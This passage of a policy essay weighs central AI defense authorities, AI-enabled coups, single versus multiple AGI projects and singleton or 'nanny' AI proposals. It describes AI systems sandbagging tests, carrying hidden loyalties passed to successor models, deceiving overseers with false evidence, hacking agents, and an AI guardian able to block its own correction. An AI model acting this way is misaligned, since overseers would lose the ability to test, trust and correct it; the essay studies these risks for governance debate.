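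Bostrom has long recommended something similar, but he would also slow the dangerous technologies, which requires someone with the power to do so. He thinks protective technology should come before the threat if possible, and otherwise as soon as possible after it. He doubts this can be a complete solution, because some threats may remain much easier to create than to stop. In the example of ten weapons, a country with excellent protection against nine could still lose to the tenth.

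Still, partial protection can reduce the need for control. If good defenses exist against engineered diseases but not against swarms of tiny drones, governments could allow AI systems that can design such diseases and restrict only those that can also design the drones. Better defenses may also let the world tolerate a few places that escape enforcement.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a central authority for nuclear energy. Advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed it. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, revised the design and presented it on June 14. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

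The authority Baruch proposed would have owned or managed all atomic activities that could threaten world security, including every plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and it would have owned the material those plants made. It would have inspected and licensed less dangerous work, surveyed the world's uranium and thorium, and taken control of both. It would also have had the sole right to research atomic explosives, because he thought it could recognize misuse only if it knew more than anyone else. National atomic agencies would have been subordinate to it as far as its work required.

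This monopoly would have made inspection easier, because any dangerous plant not run by the authority would have been an obvious violation. If countries could run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. The same reasoning could apply to an AI authority with a monopoly on the largest training runs, since any other computing center preparing such a run would be breaking the rules.

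Baruch wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world. In their original design, the advisers meant this to leave a balance among states if the authority collapsed, as *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains. But it would also have given each host country something to seize. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need 12 months or less.

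Because of this short warning time, Baruch wanted to abolish the veto, though only for violations of the atomic agreement. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that punishment had to be immediate and certain. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war. The Soviet Union could not have vetoed an American attack, and a vote against the Soviet Union would not have made a war any easier to win.

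The Soviet Union had good reasons to distrust the plan. It would have had to open its resources to a survey early, while the United States would have kept its bombs until later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have stopped partway after giving up little. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, most members of the UN General Assembly were also closer to the United States, so the Soviet Union's veto protected it from being outvoted. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. The Americans refused to give up their bombs first because they feared Soviet troops in Europe.

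Stalin probably would not have accepted a fairer plan either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that he had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons. In December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

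The plan faced so many obstacles that its failure is weak evidence that no such authority could work. But the failure does suggest that a country with a lead in AI would have to give up something valuable early, before its rivals had revealed their own programs.

### Control after Baruch

Countries later limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a world authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) takes this as a sign that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. Bostrom notes that only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima, partly thanks to treaties. But he adds that decades of effort brought only limited disarmament and that the threat of nuclear war remains.

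AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in most of the ways that Zaidi and Dafoe consider. Private companies develop most of it, it already has great economic value, and other countries find it harder to verify what a developer is doing. A country that can be sure of retaliating gains little from more nuclear weapons, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. However, they think that today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and have more interests in common, which would make control easier.

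ControlAI, a campaign group, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the Baruch Plan shows how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit humanity, and that AI agreements should make it easier for them to give it up. The group's 2024 plan calls for three international bodies: a commission to set and enforce limits on AI development, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal to settle disputes.

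Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, drafted a narrower treaty in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4, released in 2023, probably required. It would also track advanced chips, check how their owners used them, and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. Unlike Baruch's authority, the coalition would not need to own the technology. But it would depend on member governments to place large computing clusters in their territory under monitoring, and an AI could still run on any clusters a government missed.

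## How could a defense authority become a ruler?

Governments would create a defense authority legally and for a good reason, so its leaders would already hold power. To become rulers, they would only have to stop answering to the people who appointed them. This has usually been difficult because anyone seizing a country needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove that need.

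They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks like designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. They mostly discuss takeovers of single countries. They count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An international authority could become a ruler in much the same ways as a national leader could, and it would already have several things that a plotter would otherwise have to acquire.

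### Sole access to the strongest AI

If everyone had equally capable AI, a small group would struggle to take over, because others could use their own AI to resist. But a defense authority would probably have better AI than anyone else. Its members would want this advantage because they might otherwise lose to the misaligned AI, and to keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could afford to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that matches human workers. The estimate assumes that AI will need about as much computation as a human brain does, and the range is wide because nobody knows how much that is. An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so even a million copies would do the work of nearly five million people.

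Within the authority, even fewer people might have access to the strongest models. Researchers currently need these models to do their jobs, but if AI took over the research, a director could dismiss the researchers and keep the models for himself. He could also have the models deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders would underestimate their abilities.

Defensive work can provide the means of attack. Defenders must find security flaws before they can repair them, and a list of unrepaired flaws shows how to break in. An authority that searched the world's military systems for flaws a rogue AI might exploit could use what it found to disable those militaries. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several parties to monitor such work.

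In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible, mainly because targeted disruption would require fewer people to cooperate. *The coup that arrived early* (2026) goes further and claims that the present had begun to resemble the threats Davidson and colleagues described, which seems exaggerated. Anthropic did keep a powerful model from the public, one of the conditions they warned about, but nobody used it to seize power.

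### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

A coup can succeed with few soldiers. In 1967, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But the rest of the army has to stand aside, and any of the plotters may refuse to take part or reveal the plot.

Suppose each soldier asked to join a coup has a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, independently of the others. The chance that everyone goes along is about 35% with ten soldiers and 0.003% with 100. If the plotter instead has 100 drones that run the same model and receive the same order, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is about 90%, and adding more drones barely changes it.

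Whether AI soldiers would obey depends on their training. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to deploy military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when these conflict. A defense authority would have a similar problem. Its commander could use robots that obey every order to carry out a coup, but robots that judge the law for themselves might refuse a legitimate order to shut down a data center from which a rogue AI was escaping. A commander with very capable AI could also use it to search for a legal loophole that the robots would accept but a human officer would not take seriously.

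Ideally, no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, and perhaps a judge. This would slow the response, but the authority could limit the delay by requiring fewer approvals to disconnect computers than to act against people or governments.

Officials can also restrain a ruler by resigning, leaking documents or carrying out orders slowly, and ordinary workers can strike. A ruler whose AI systems did all of these people's work would have little to fear from a strike. He could even replace the people who had helped him take power, which no dictator has been able to do completely.

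### Hidden loyalties

A director may be able to gain control without open obedience by using AI systems with a secret loyalty, meaning that they appear to serve an institution while actually advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues describe how a director could order the AI systems that do the authority's research to build this loyalty into their successors. Those successors would pass it on to the next generation they design, until systems that share it control weapons in several armies. An army may test its new drones carefully, but the AI that designed them will already have had the chance to prepare them for the tests.

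In one fictional illustration, Dr. Nathan Reeves leads Project Prometheus, a single American AI project. Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The director of a defense authority might act for similar reasons, believing that elected leaders were about to do something reckless.

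This would be hard today. Developers can train AI systems to deceive their users, but the deception is crude, and inserting it takes extensive technical work that colleagues would notice. Auditors can also detect it. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

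Auditors of a defense authority would therefore need to see its training data and code, which it might want to keep secret for security reasons. They would also need their own AI, nearly as capable as the authority's. If the authority had a large lead, nobody outside could check its systems, and if it checked them itself, the AI doing the checking might share the hidden loyalty.

### Surveillance and a wider mission

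To find a rogue AI, an authority would have to monitor large computing centers and perhaps what people ask their AI systems to do. The same records could show who was organizing a protest or advising an opposition party. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues warn that cheap AI labor would let a leader use these powers fully, for example by enforcing minor laws only against opponents.

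The authority's mission could also grow in steps that each seem reasonable. It might begin by tracking rogue AI systems, then investigate people who help them, and then suppress the systems' propaganda. If it decided that critics who wanted to cut its budget were making humanity less safe, it could treat them as part of the threat. No one has to plan this from the start. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters are people who at first want much less power than they end up taking.

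Rules can block some of these steps, but *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that people in authority might remove rules that become inconvenient. Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful, because a government can't change an AI company's terms of service by itself and many leaders would take power only if an easy opportunity arose. Preventing such opportunities therefore helps.

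### The One Ring

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares the One Ring from *The Lord of the Rings* to a single AI project that becomes powerful enough to control everyone else. The Ring lets its owner dominate the world but corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his essay is one-sided and that such a project may still be the best option available.

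In Cotton-Barratt's explanation of how power corrupts, most people want some good things and some selfish ones, and society rewards them for acting well and punishes them for acting badly. Since people are not very good at hiding their motives, it's often easier to become decent than to pretend. Someone with enough power no longer depends on these rewards, and the people around him stop telling him when he is wrong. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same happens to organizations.

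A powerful position also attracts people who want power, and those willing to cheat are more likely to get it. Suppose 5% of the candidates to lead an authority would abuse the position, and each is four times as likely to be chosen as an honest candidate. About 17% of directors would then be abusers. The chance of at least one abuser among ten directors would be about 85%, compared with 40% if directors were chosen at random. A good first director is therefore little reassurance if the authority is permanent.

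Even a well-meaning director has a reason to keep his power, because he can give it up later but may never get it back once he does. Cotton-Barratt thinks an international coalition would be better than a company or a single country, but he would still doubt its legitimacy unless citizens had agreed to it, and they might have little time to do so if AI advanced quickly.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, which discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes the claim that power corrupts. It argues that competition for power, rather than power itself, has corrupted rulers, and that someone whose power was secure would probably become better over time. Cotton-Barratt accepts a small part of this, since a person with absolute power would no longer have to do unethical things to gain more. But no ruler has ever been completely secure, so history can't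 settle the question. Before a defense authority became secure, its leaders would also face the competition that both sides consider harmful.

### How Athens came to rule its allies

The Delian League was a defensive alliance that became an empire. Greek cities founded it in 478 BC, soon after driving back a Persian invasion. According to Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the allies disliked the Spartan commander Pausanias and willingly accepted Athens as their leader. The members were independent and made decisions in a common congress on the island of Delos, where they also kept the treasury. Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay tribute in money, which Athenian officials collected.

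The first tribute was 460 talents a year. World History Encyclopedia's *The Delian League, Part 2* puts the cost of running a trireme, a warship with about 200 rowers, at half a talent a month. This matches a wage of half a drachma a day per rower, since a talent was 6,000 drachmas. If the members paid all 460 talents in cash, the tribute could keep about 115 triremes at sea for eight months a year, or about half as many if rowers earned a full drachma a day.

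The League's targets changed within about fifteen years. It first captured Eion, a town in northern Greece, from the Persians. It then took the island of Scyros, enslaved the inhabitants and settled Athenians there. It also went to war with Carystus, a Greek city. When Naxos, a member, left the League, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls this the first time the alliance broke its own terms by subjugating an ally. Thasos revolted around 465 BC over its trade and a mine, and lost its ships and its possessions on the mainland.

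Thucydides partly blames the allies. Most of them had tired of military service and arranged to pay money instead of sending ships. Athens used the money to enlarge its own navy, and allies that later revolted lacked the resources and experience to fight.

For example, suppose Athens starts with 100 ships and ten allies have 20 each, so the allies together have twice as many as Athens. If eight of them pay Athens to build and crew 160 ships instead of supplying their own, the League still has 300 ships to use against Persia, but Athens now has 260 of them and the allies have 40.

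Athens moved the treasury from Delos to its own city in 454 BC and kept collecting tribute after the fighting with Persia had largely ended. Smith, in *A Smaller History of Ancient Greece*, names the size of the tribute and the misuse of the money among the main causes of the allies' growing discontent.

The closest parallel with AI would be countries paying a central laboratory to defend them and letting their own experts go. After ten years they might be unable to run a defense without it, or even to judge whether it was doing its job. As with the allies' ships, they would lose their independence through a series of convenient choices, without being conquered.

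Naxos could not use the ships that Athens built, but a laboratory can give every member country a copy of its defensive AI. Members would keep some independence if they also had the computers to run it and people who understood it. Some would also have nuclear weapons, so an authority could not besiege them as Athens besieged Naxos unless its AI could disable those weapons.

In other respects, members of a worldwide defense authority would be worse off than Athens's allies were. Athens needed thousands of rowers, many of them citizens who could vote, while an authority with AI soldiers would need hardly anyone. Athens also interfered little in its allies' internal affairs unless they rebelled, partly because it would have been expensive, and AI could make close supervision cheap. Finally, members would have no outside power to turn to. Athens's allies could turn to Sparta or even Persia,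 and Athens lost its empire in 404 BC after those two joined forces against it.

Keeping some forces may not be enough either. Samos still had a fleet when it revolted in 440 BC. It held out for about nine months before surrendering, and Athens took its ships too. A member would probably also need allies who would fight alongside it.

### One target for the misaligned AI

An authority could also fail without anyone in it wanting power. If it controls the whole defense, it is a single point of failure, and a misaligned AI could defeat the whole defense by deceiving or capturing that one organization.

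A misaligned AI could give the authority false evidence that another AI system, or another country, was the real threat. The authority might respond by shutting down the systems best able to expose the deception. The misaligned AI could also become the authority's adviser. Davidson and colleagues describe a military in which most officers consult the same AI because it is better than its rivals. Whoever controls that system can have every copy give the same advice at once, such as to support a coup that has supposedly already succeeded. A misaligned adviser could do this for its own purposes.

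A director who planned a coup would add to the risk from misaligned AI. In the comments on a LessWrong post announcing *AI-enabled coups*, one of its authors argues that the plotter would have to trust AI to help him seize power, and couldn't ask many people to supervise it because most would oppose him. A misaligned AI could help him win and then take control itself. It might leave him in office for a while because foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a person. In the same discussion, a reader worries that hackers might impersonate a trusted official or secretly alter the training code.

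Whether dividing the authority would help depends on what the AI needs to do. Suppose it has a 10% chance of deceiving any one defender. If it needs a single authority's approval to launch an attack, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it needs approval from three of five independent bodies, it succeeds about 0.9% of the time. But if each of the five guards its own territory and the AI needs only one place to hide, it succeeds 41% of the time. So it makes sense to require several bodies to approve a dangerous action, but dividing the search for a hidden AI may help it escape.

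The 0.9% figure also holds only if the five bodies make mistakes independently. If they all rely on one model, the AI may deceive all five with the same trick, and its chance of success would rise back toward 10%. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

### How likely is it?

The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Tom Davidson's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, which is a personal judgment rather than a measured frequency. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that military coups have been common where people could get away with them and that democracy has been the exception in history. Both claims are true of the past, but we can't infer from them how well people will control future AI. Any estimate must also assume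 something about how many leaders would want to seize power, and Davidson and his coauthors make no claim about this.

The LessWrong estimate of about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future is not directly comparable to an estimate of coup risk, because a coup might affect only one country. To estimate the risk from a defense authority, we would need to know how its powers and safeguards differed from those of an ordinary government or AI company.

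### Isn't human tyranny still better than AI takeover?

Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, and a human takeover would destroy only 10% of it. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a higher chance of human takeover would then be good, as long as the chance of AI takeover was above 10%.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of AI takeover, which would lose all of the future's value, and an 80% chance that nobody takes over. The expected loss is 20% of that value. Now add a 10% chance of human takeover, taken proportionally from the other two outcomes, and assume it would lose a tenth of the future's value. The chance of AI takeover falls to 18%, and the chance that nobody takes over falls to 72%. The expected loss is now 18% plus a tenth of 10%, or 19%.

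One of the coup researchers replied that human takeover would mostly replace the good outcome. If an AI could seize a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, the researcher argued, alignment was probably working, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the whole 10% comes from the good outcome, the expected loss rises to 21%. Under these assumptions, human takeover is worth risking only if it would prevent an AI takeover in more than a tenth of the cases where it happened. If tyranny would destroy half of the future's value, human takeover would have to prevent an AI takeover in more than half of those cases.

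Davidson (2025) doubts that human tyranny would be much better than AI takeover. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a Forethought note that he describes as rough, he argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, since current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He concedes that future systems may get more training for economic output and less for good behavior. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

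Comparing the average AI with the average person may mislead, because an AI or a person that seizes the world is probably much worse than average, as a passage in a forum copy of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out. We also know much less about what AI systems will value than about what people value. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, and both follow bell curves. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those that score below 30 would seize power, the AI systems that do so average about 14 and the people about 26, even though AI systems score higher overall.

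So we can't assume that human tyranny is either much better than AI takeover or just as bad. The objection is also strongest when the only alternatives are a central authority and defeat. If a federated design could prevent most AI takeovers with less risk of tyranny, we wouldn't have to choose between those two.

### Wouldn't power concentrate anyway?

Power could become concentrated even without a central authority. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could give small groups the productive power of millions of people. They discussed deliberate power grabs as well as shifts in the distribution of wealth, which can happen without anyone planning them. Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including some of today's elites, but she thinks they might still fail to coordinate against it.

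Davidson and colleagues mention that an AI company could outgrow its country without breaking any law. If a company produced 1% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would produce more than half after about 12 years. The government might also come to depend on taxing AI instead of workers. Countries that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

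A defense authority could help prevent this if it could inspect AI companies and stop the largest one from using its lead to crush the others. But Davidson and colleagues also list government centralization among the trends that could leave the world with only one frontier project. If the authority built the strongest AI itself, its director would replace the head of a company as the person with too much power. The objection is therefore a much better argument for a regulator with inspectors and fines than for a monopoly on frontier AI.

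## Is one AI project safer than several?

A monopoly on frontier AI would concentrate power, but it might still be worth having if rival developers were more likely than a single developer to lose control of their AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these risks in Forethought's rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They compare several competing AGI developers with a single project, which the US government could create by merging the companies or by shutting down all but the leader. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, because they see no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China.

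They define centralization narrowly, to mean that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Development would not count as centralized if several companies did pre-training, even if a regulator had to approve each large run.

### Racing

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but maybe not by much. It would end the rivalry that tempts American companies to neglect safety, but teams within one project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, for example when companies look for flaws in one another's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible.

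It is unclear whether merging the US projects into one would reduce racing with China. Pooling the companies' computers could give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work may matter most. But China might merge its own projects and speed up. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop.

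Suppose the leading American developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of China. It can pause for three months before anyone catches up, while a merged American project could pause for nine. If the merger made China work twice as fast, the lead over China would shrink to four and a half months. If it made China work three times as fast, the lead would shrink to three months, and the merger would have gained no time. The American companies could get the full nine months without merging if a law made them all pause together.

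Bureaucracy might slow a merged project down. Hadshar and Davidson treat this mainly as a threat to the American lead. But in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of their note, one of them accepted that a slowdown could also help by leaving more time to solve alignment. The commenter who raised the point expected a massive slowdown and compared it to fusion research, which had many projects in the 1960s and stalled after the field centralized. Another commenter thought fusion had stalled because it needed better magnets and electronics.

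### Concentration of power

Rival companies employ experts who can recognize misconduct in each other's work, including hidden loyalties, and have a reason to expose it. A merger would remove this check. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems quickly and cheaply. A monopoly would be under less pressure to do so, and everyone else might be left with weaker AI. Finally, the project and the government would probably become more entangled, because a president could give a single project more attention.

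One reader objected that a monopolist would still want to sell its AI, since it could charge far more than its costs. An author replied that the monopolist could sell weaker models at a high markup and keep the best ones for itself.

The designers of a single project could try to limit its power by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, making it publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby politicians. Hadshar and Davidson think these rules would protect people less reliably than competition does, because a government can repeal a rule, whereas a company that stops offering good products loses customers. Both are confident that a merger would concentrate power, but they don't know whether the increase would be small or enormous. It would be smaller if one company was going to pull far ahead anyway.

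Rising training costs need not lead to a single project, though some people think they will make one inevitable. If training costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion, two projects can split the market and both make a profit. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

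### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on protecting them. But merging the projects would also show other countries how much the United States valued AGI, and they might try harder and sooner to steal the model weights. Hadshar and Davidson don't know which effect is larger. They think a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive.

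A merged project could also have more people who might leak the weights. In an example from the forum discussion, three laboratories with 100 employees each merge into one project, which the government expands to 1,000 employees. If each employee had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the annual chance of a leak would rise from about 26% to about 63%.

A critic made the opposite calculation. If a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three smaller ones, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70%. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to reduce the hacker's chance to about 21%. One author expects the US government could give two to five projects very strong protection. If so, several projects might be safe enough even if a single one would be safer.

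### Does the verdict depend on the odds of AI takeover?

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because it could lead to a permanent dictatorship and its benefits look modest. They say they could easily be wrong, because regulation might fail to control racing, several projects might be impossible to secure, or China might lack the chips to speed up. They think how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one or several.

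Their critics mainly reply that this conclusion depends on AI takeover being unlikely. The authors put the probability of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. If AI is likely to take over, it matters much less which people would otherwise have held power. One author answered that merging the projects might be a mistake even then, because it could intensify the race with China.

Suppose a merger would cut the chance of AI takeover by a quarter but add four percentage points to the chance of a human dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover is 8% without the merger, merging removes two points of risk and adds four, so it does harm. If the chance is 40%, merging removes ten points and adds four, which lowers the total risk. The break-even point is 16%. But if the merger intensified the race with China enough to make AI takeover more likely, a higher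 starting risk would not be a reason to merge. The critics therefore also need to show that a single project would make takeover less likely.

One critic used Bostrom's urn to argue that more projects mean more risk. Each project draws its own ball, and a single misaligned AI could be catastrophic. If each project independently has a 5% chance of producing one, the risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. An author replied that each project also adds a chance to solve alignment, and that one responsible developer could share its solution or show the others that their methods are dangerous.

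Suppose five projects each have an independent 40% chance of solving alignment. If one success can protect everyone, the chance of a good outcome is 92%, compared with 40% for a single project. If one failure is fatal, the chance is 1%. In Hirshleifer's terms, alignment is a best-shot task in the first case and a weakest-link task in the second. Real projects use similar methods and would often succeed or fail together, so both figures would be closer to 40%.

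The author thought that one good project could save the rest for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world. In a later comment, one of the authors had become more worried about racing and thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six, which is a reason to oppose a monopoly but not every merger.

### One body for pre-training

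The forum discussion also produced a design between one project and several. A single Pre-Training Project would carry out the largest pre-training runs and test the models for catastrophic risks. It could do whatever further training this work required, including training AI agents to do AI research, but nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them. Western developers would no longer race to do larger pre-training runs, and the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying.

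Outsiders could easily check some of these restrictions, since people would notice if the project sold a product or paid for political advertisements. They would find it much harder to see how the project used its models internally. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ calculations over 100 days, and one AI worker needs 10²⁰ calculations a day. When the run ends, the same computers could run 100,000 AI workers, which the project's leaders could have study alignment or plan a coup. To prevent a coup, inspectors would need to see what the computers were doing, and someone outside the project would need the power to shut the computers down.

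The companies might not be much of a check on the project. If they could use the models only through the project's servers, the project could cut them off or quietly give them a weaker version. If they had their own copies of the weights, they could keep working during a dispute, but thieves would have at least six more places to steal the weights from. The companies might also lose the staff who knew how to pre-train a model.

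The race might also continue, because much of the ability of recent models comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, and companies could compete on that instead. The rules could limit all large-scale training, but then the central project would do more of the work and have even more power. The person who proposed the design acknowledged that more study was needed on whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power. The design still looks safer than an ordinary monopoly, because several companies would lose money if the project withheld its models, and they would probably complain.

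### What happened in 2026

American AI developers have not yet merged, and no single company is far ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's view that a monopoly is not inevitable. But it also means that a company has little time to pause alone, and that even a merged US project would probably have less than a year before Chinese models caught up.

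AI companies have become more willing to slow down together, at least in public. On September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But a joint pause may be illegal under antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) warned in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, and a lawsuit has since accused four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that a voluntary accord from September 29 may give companies some legal cover, because it provides for regular meetings to set safety standards. A single project could pause without an agreement between rivals.

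Regulation has made less progress. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law, but the lack of progress still weakens the case against a merger, because that case relies on governments being able to control racing in some other way.

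Anthropic also slowed down on its own, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. So competition doesn't always prevent caution, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the delay. The blog also reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

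The evidence for a race to the top is mixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set this example, and that this encourages others to race too. Amodei also has a stake in the strategy, and a practice that attracts employees may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

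UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has addressed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This suggests that a private company can greatly improve its security without a merger. But these measures don't protect the weights of Anthropic's rivals, so a thief could still steal from any developer with poor security.

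## Could one AI system defend everyone?

People would still be in charge of a single AI project. Some writers have considered going further and letting one AI system defend the whole world. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) points out that making one AI safe doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. Most of the worldwide solutions it considers would leave the world with no advanced AI, with one that prevents all others, or with many that police each other.

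### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent AI could fill this role, but so could a democratic world republic or a dictator.

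A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems that independent states can't, such as arms races. An AI singleton also wouldn't have to run people's lives. Bostrom imagines one that almost nobody notices, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as basic security.

He leaves open who would set its goals, and says that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could. Correcting it would be harder, since people could do so only if it let them. An agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy can also prevent people from replacing it.

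When a state fails today, other states may overtake it or invade it, its people can emigrate, and better-run countries give reformers a model. None of this would work against a bad singleton, and surveillance might keep it in power forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping many different societies inside it. That would help against a bad economic policy, because one region could copy another, but it would help much less if the singleton were wrong, because it would rule every region.

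Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and alliances. Even if he is right, that is no reason to hurry to create one, since a singleton that forms later could be better.

### The AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI guardian, or "nanny", to give people time to work out what kind of future they wanted. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict the result. The nanny would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance.

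Goertzel would build limits into the nanny's goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to consider suggestions from thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. It would also have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

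Some of these limits are weaker than they look. The nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. It would also decide for itself what a majority would oppose, without needing a vote. Goertzel wants it to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to pursue its other goals. Such technology might include an AI strong enough to correct it. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* even allows for a nanny with no time limit, which would prevent the Singularity forever.

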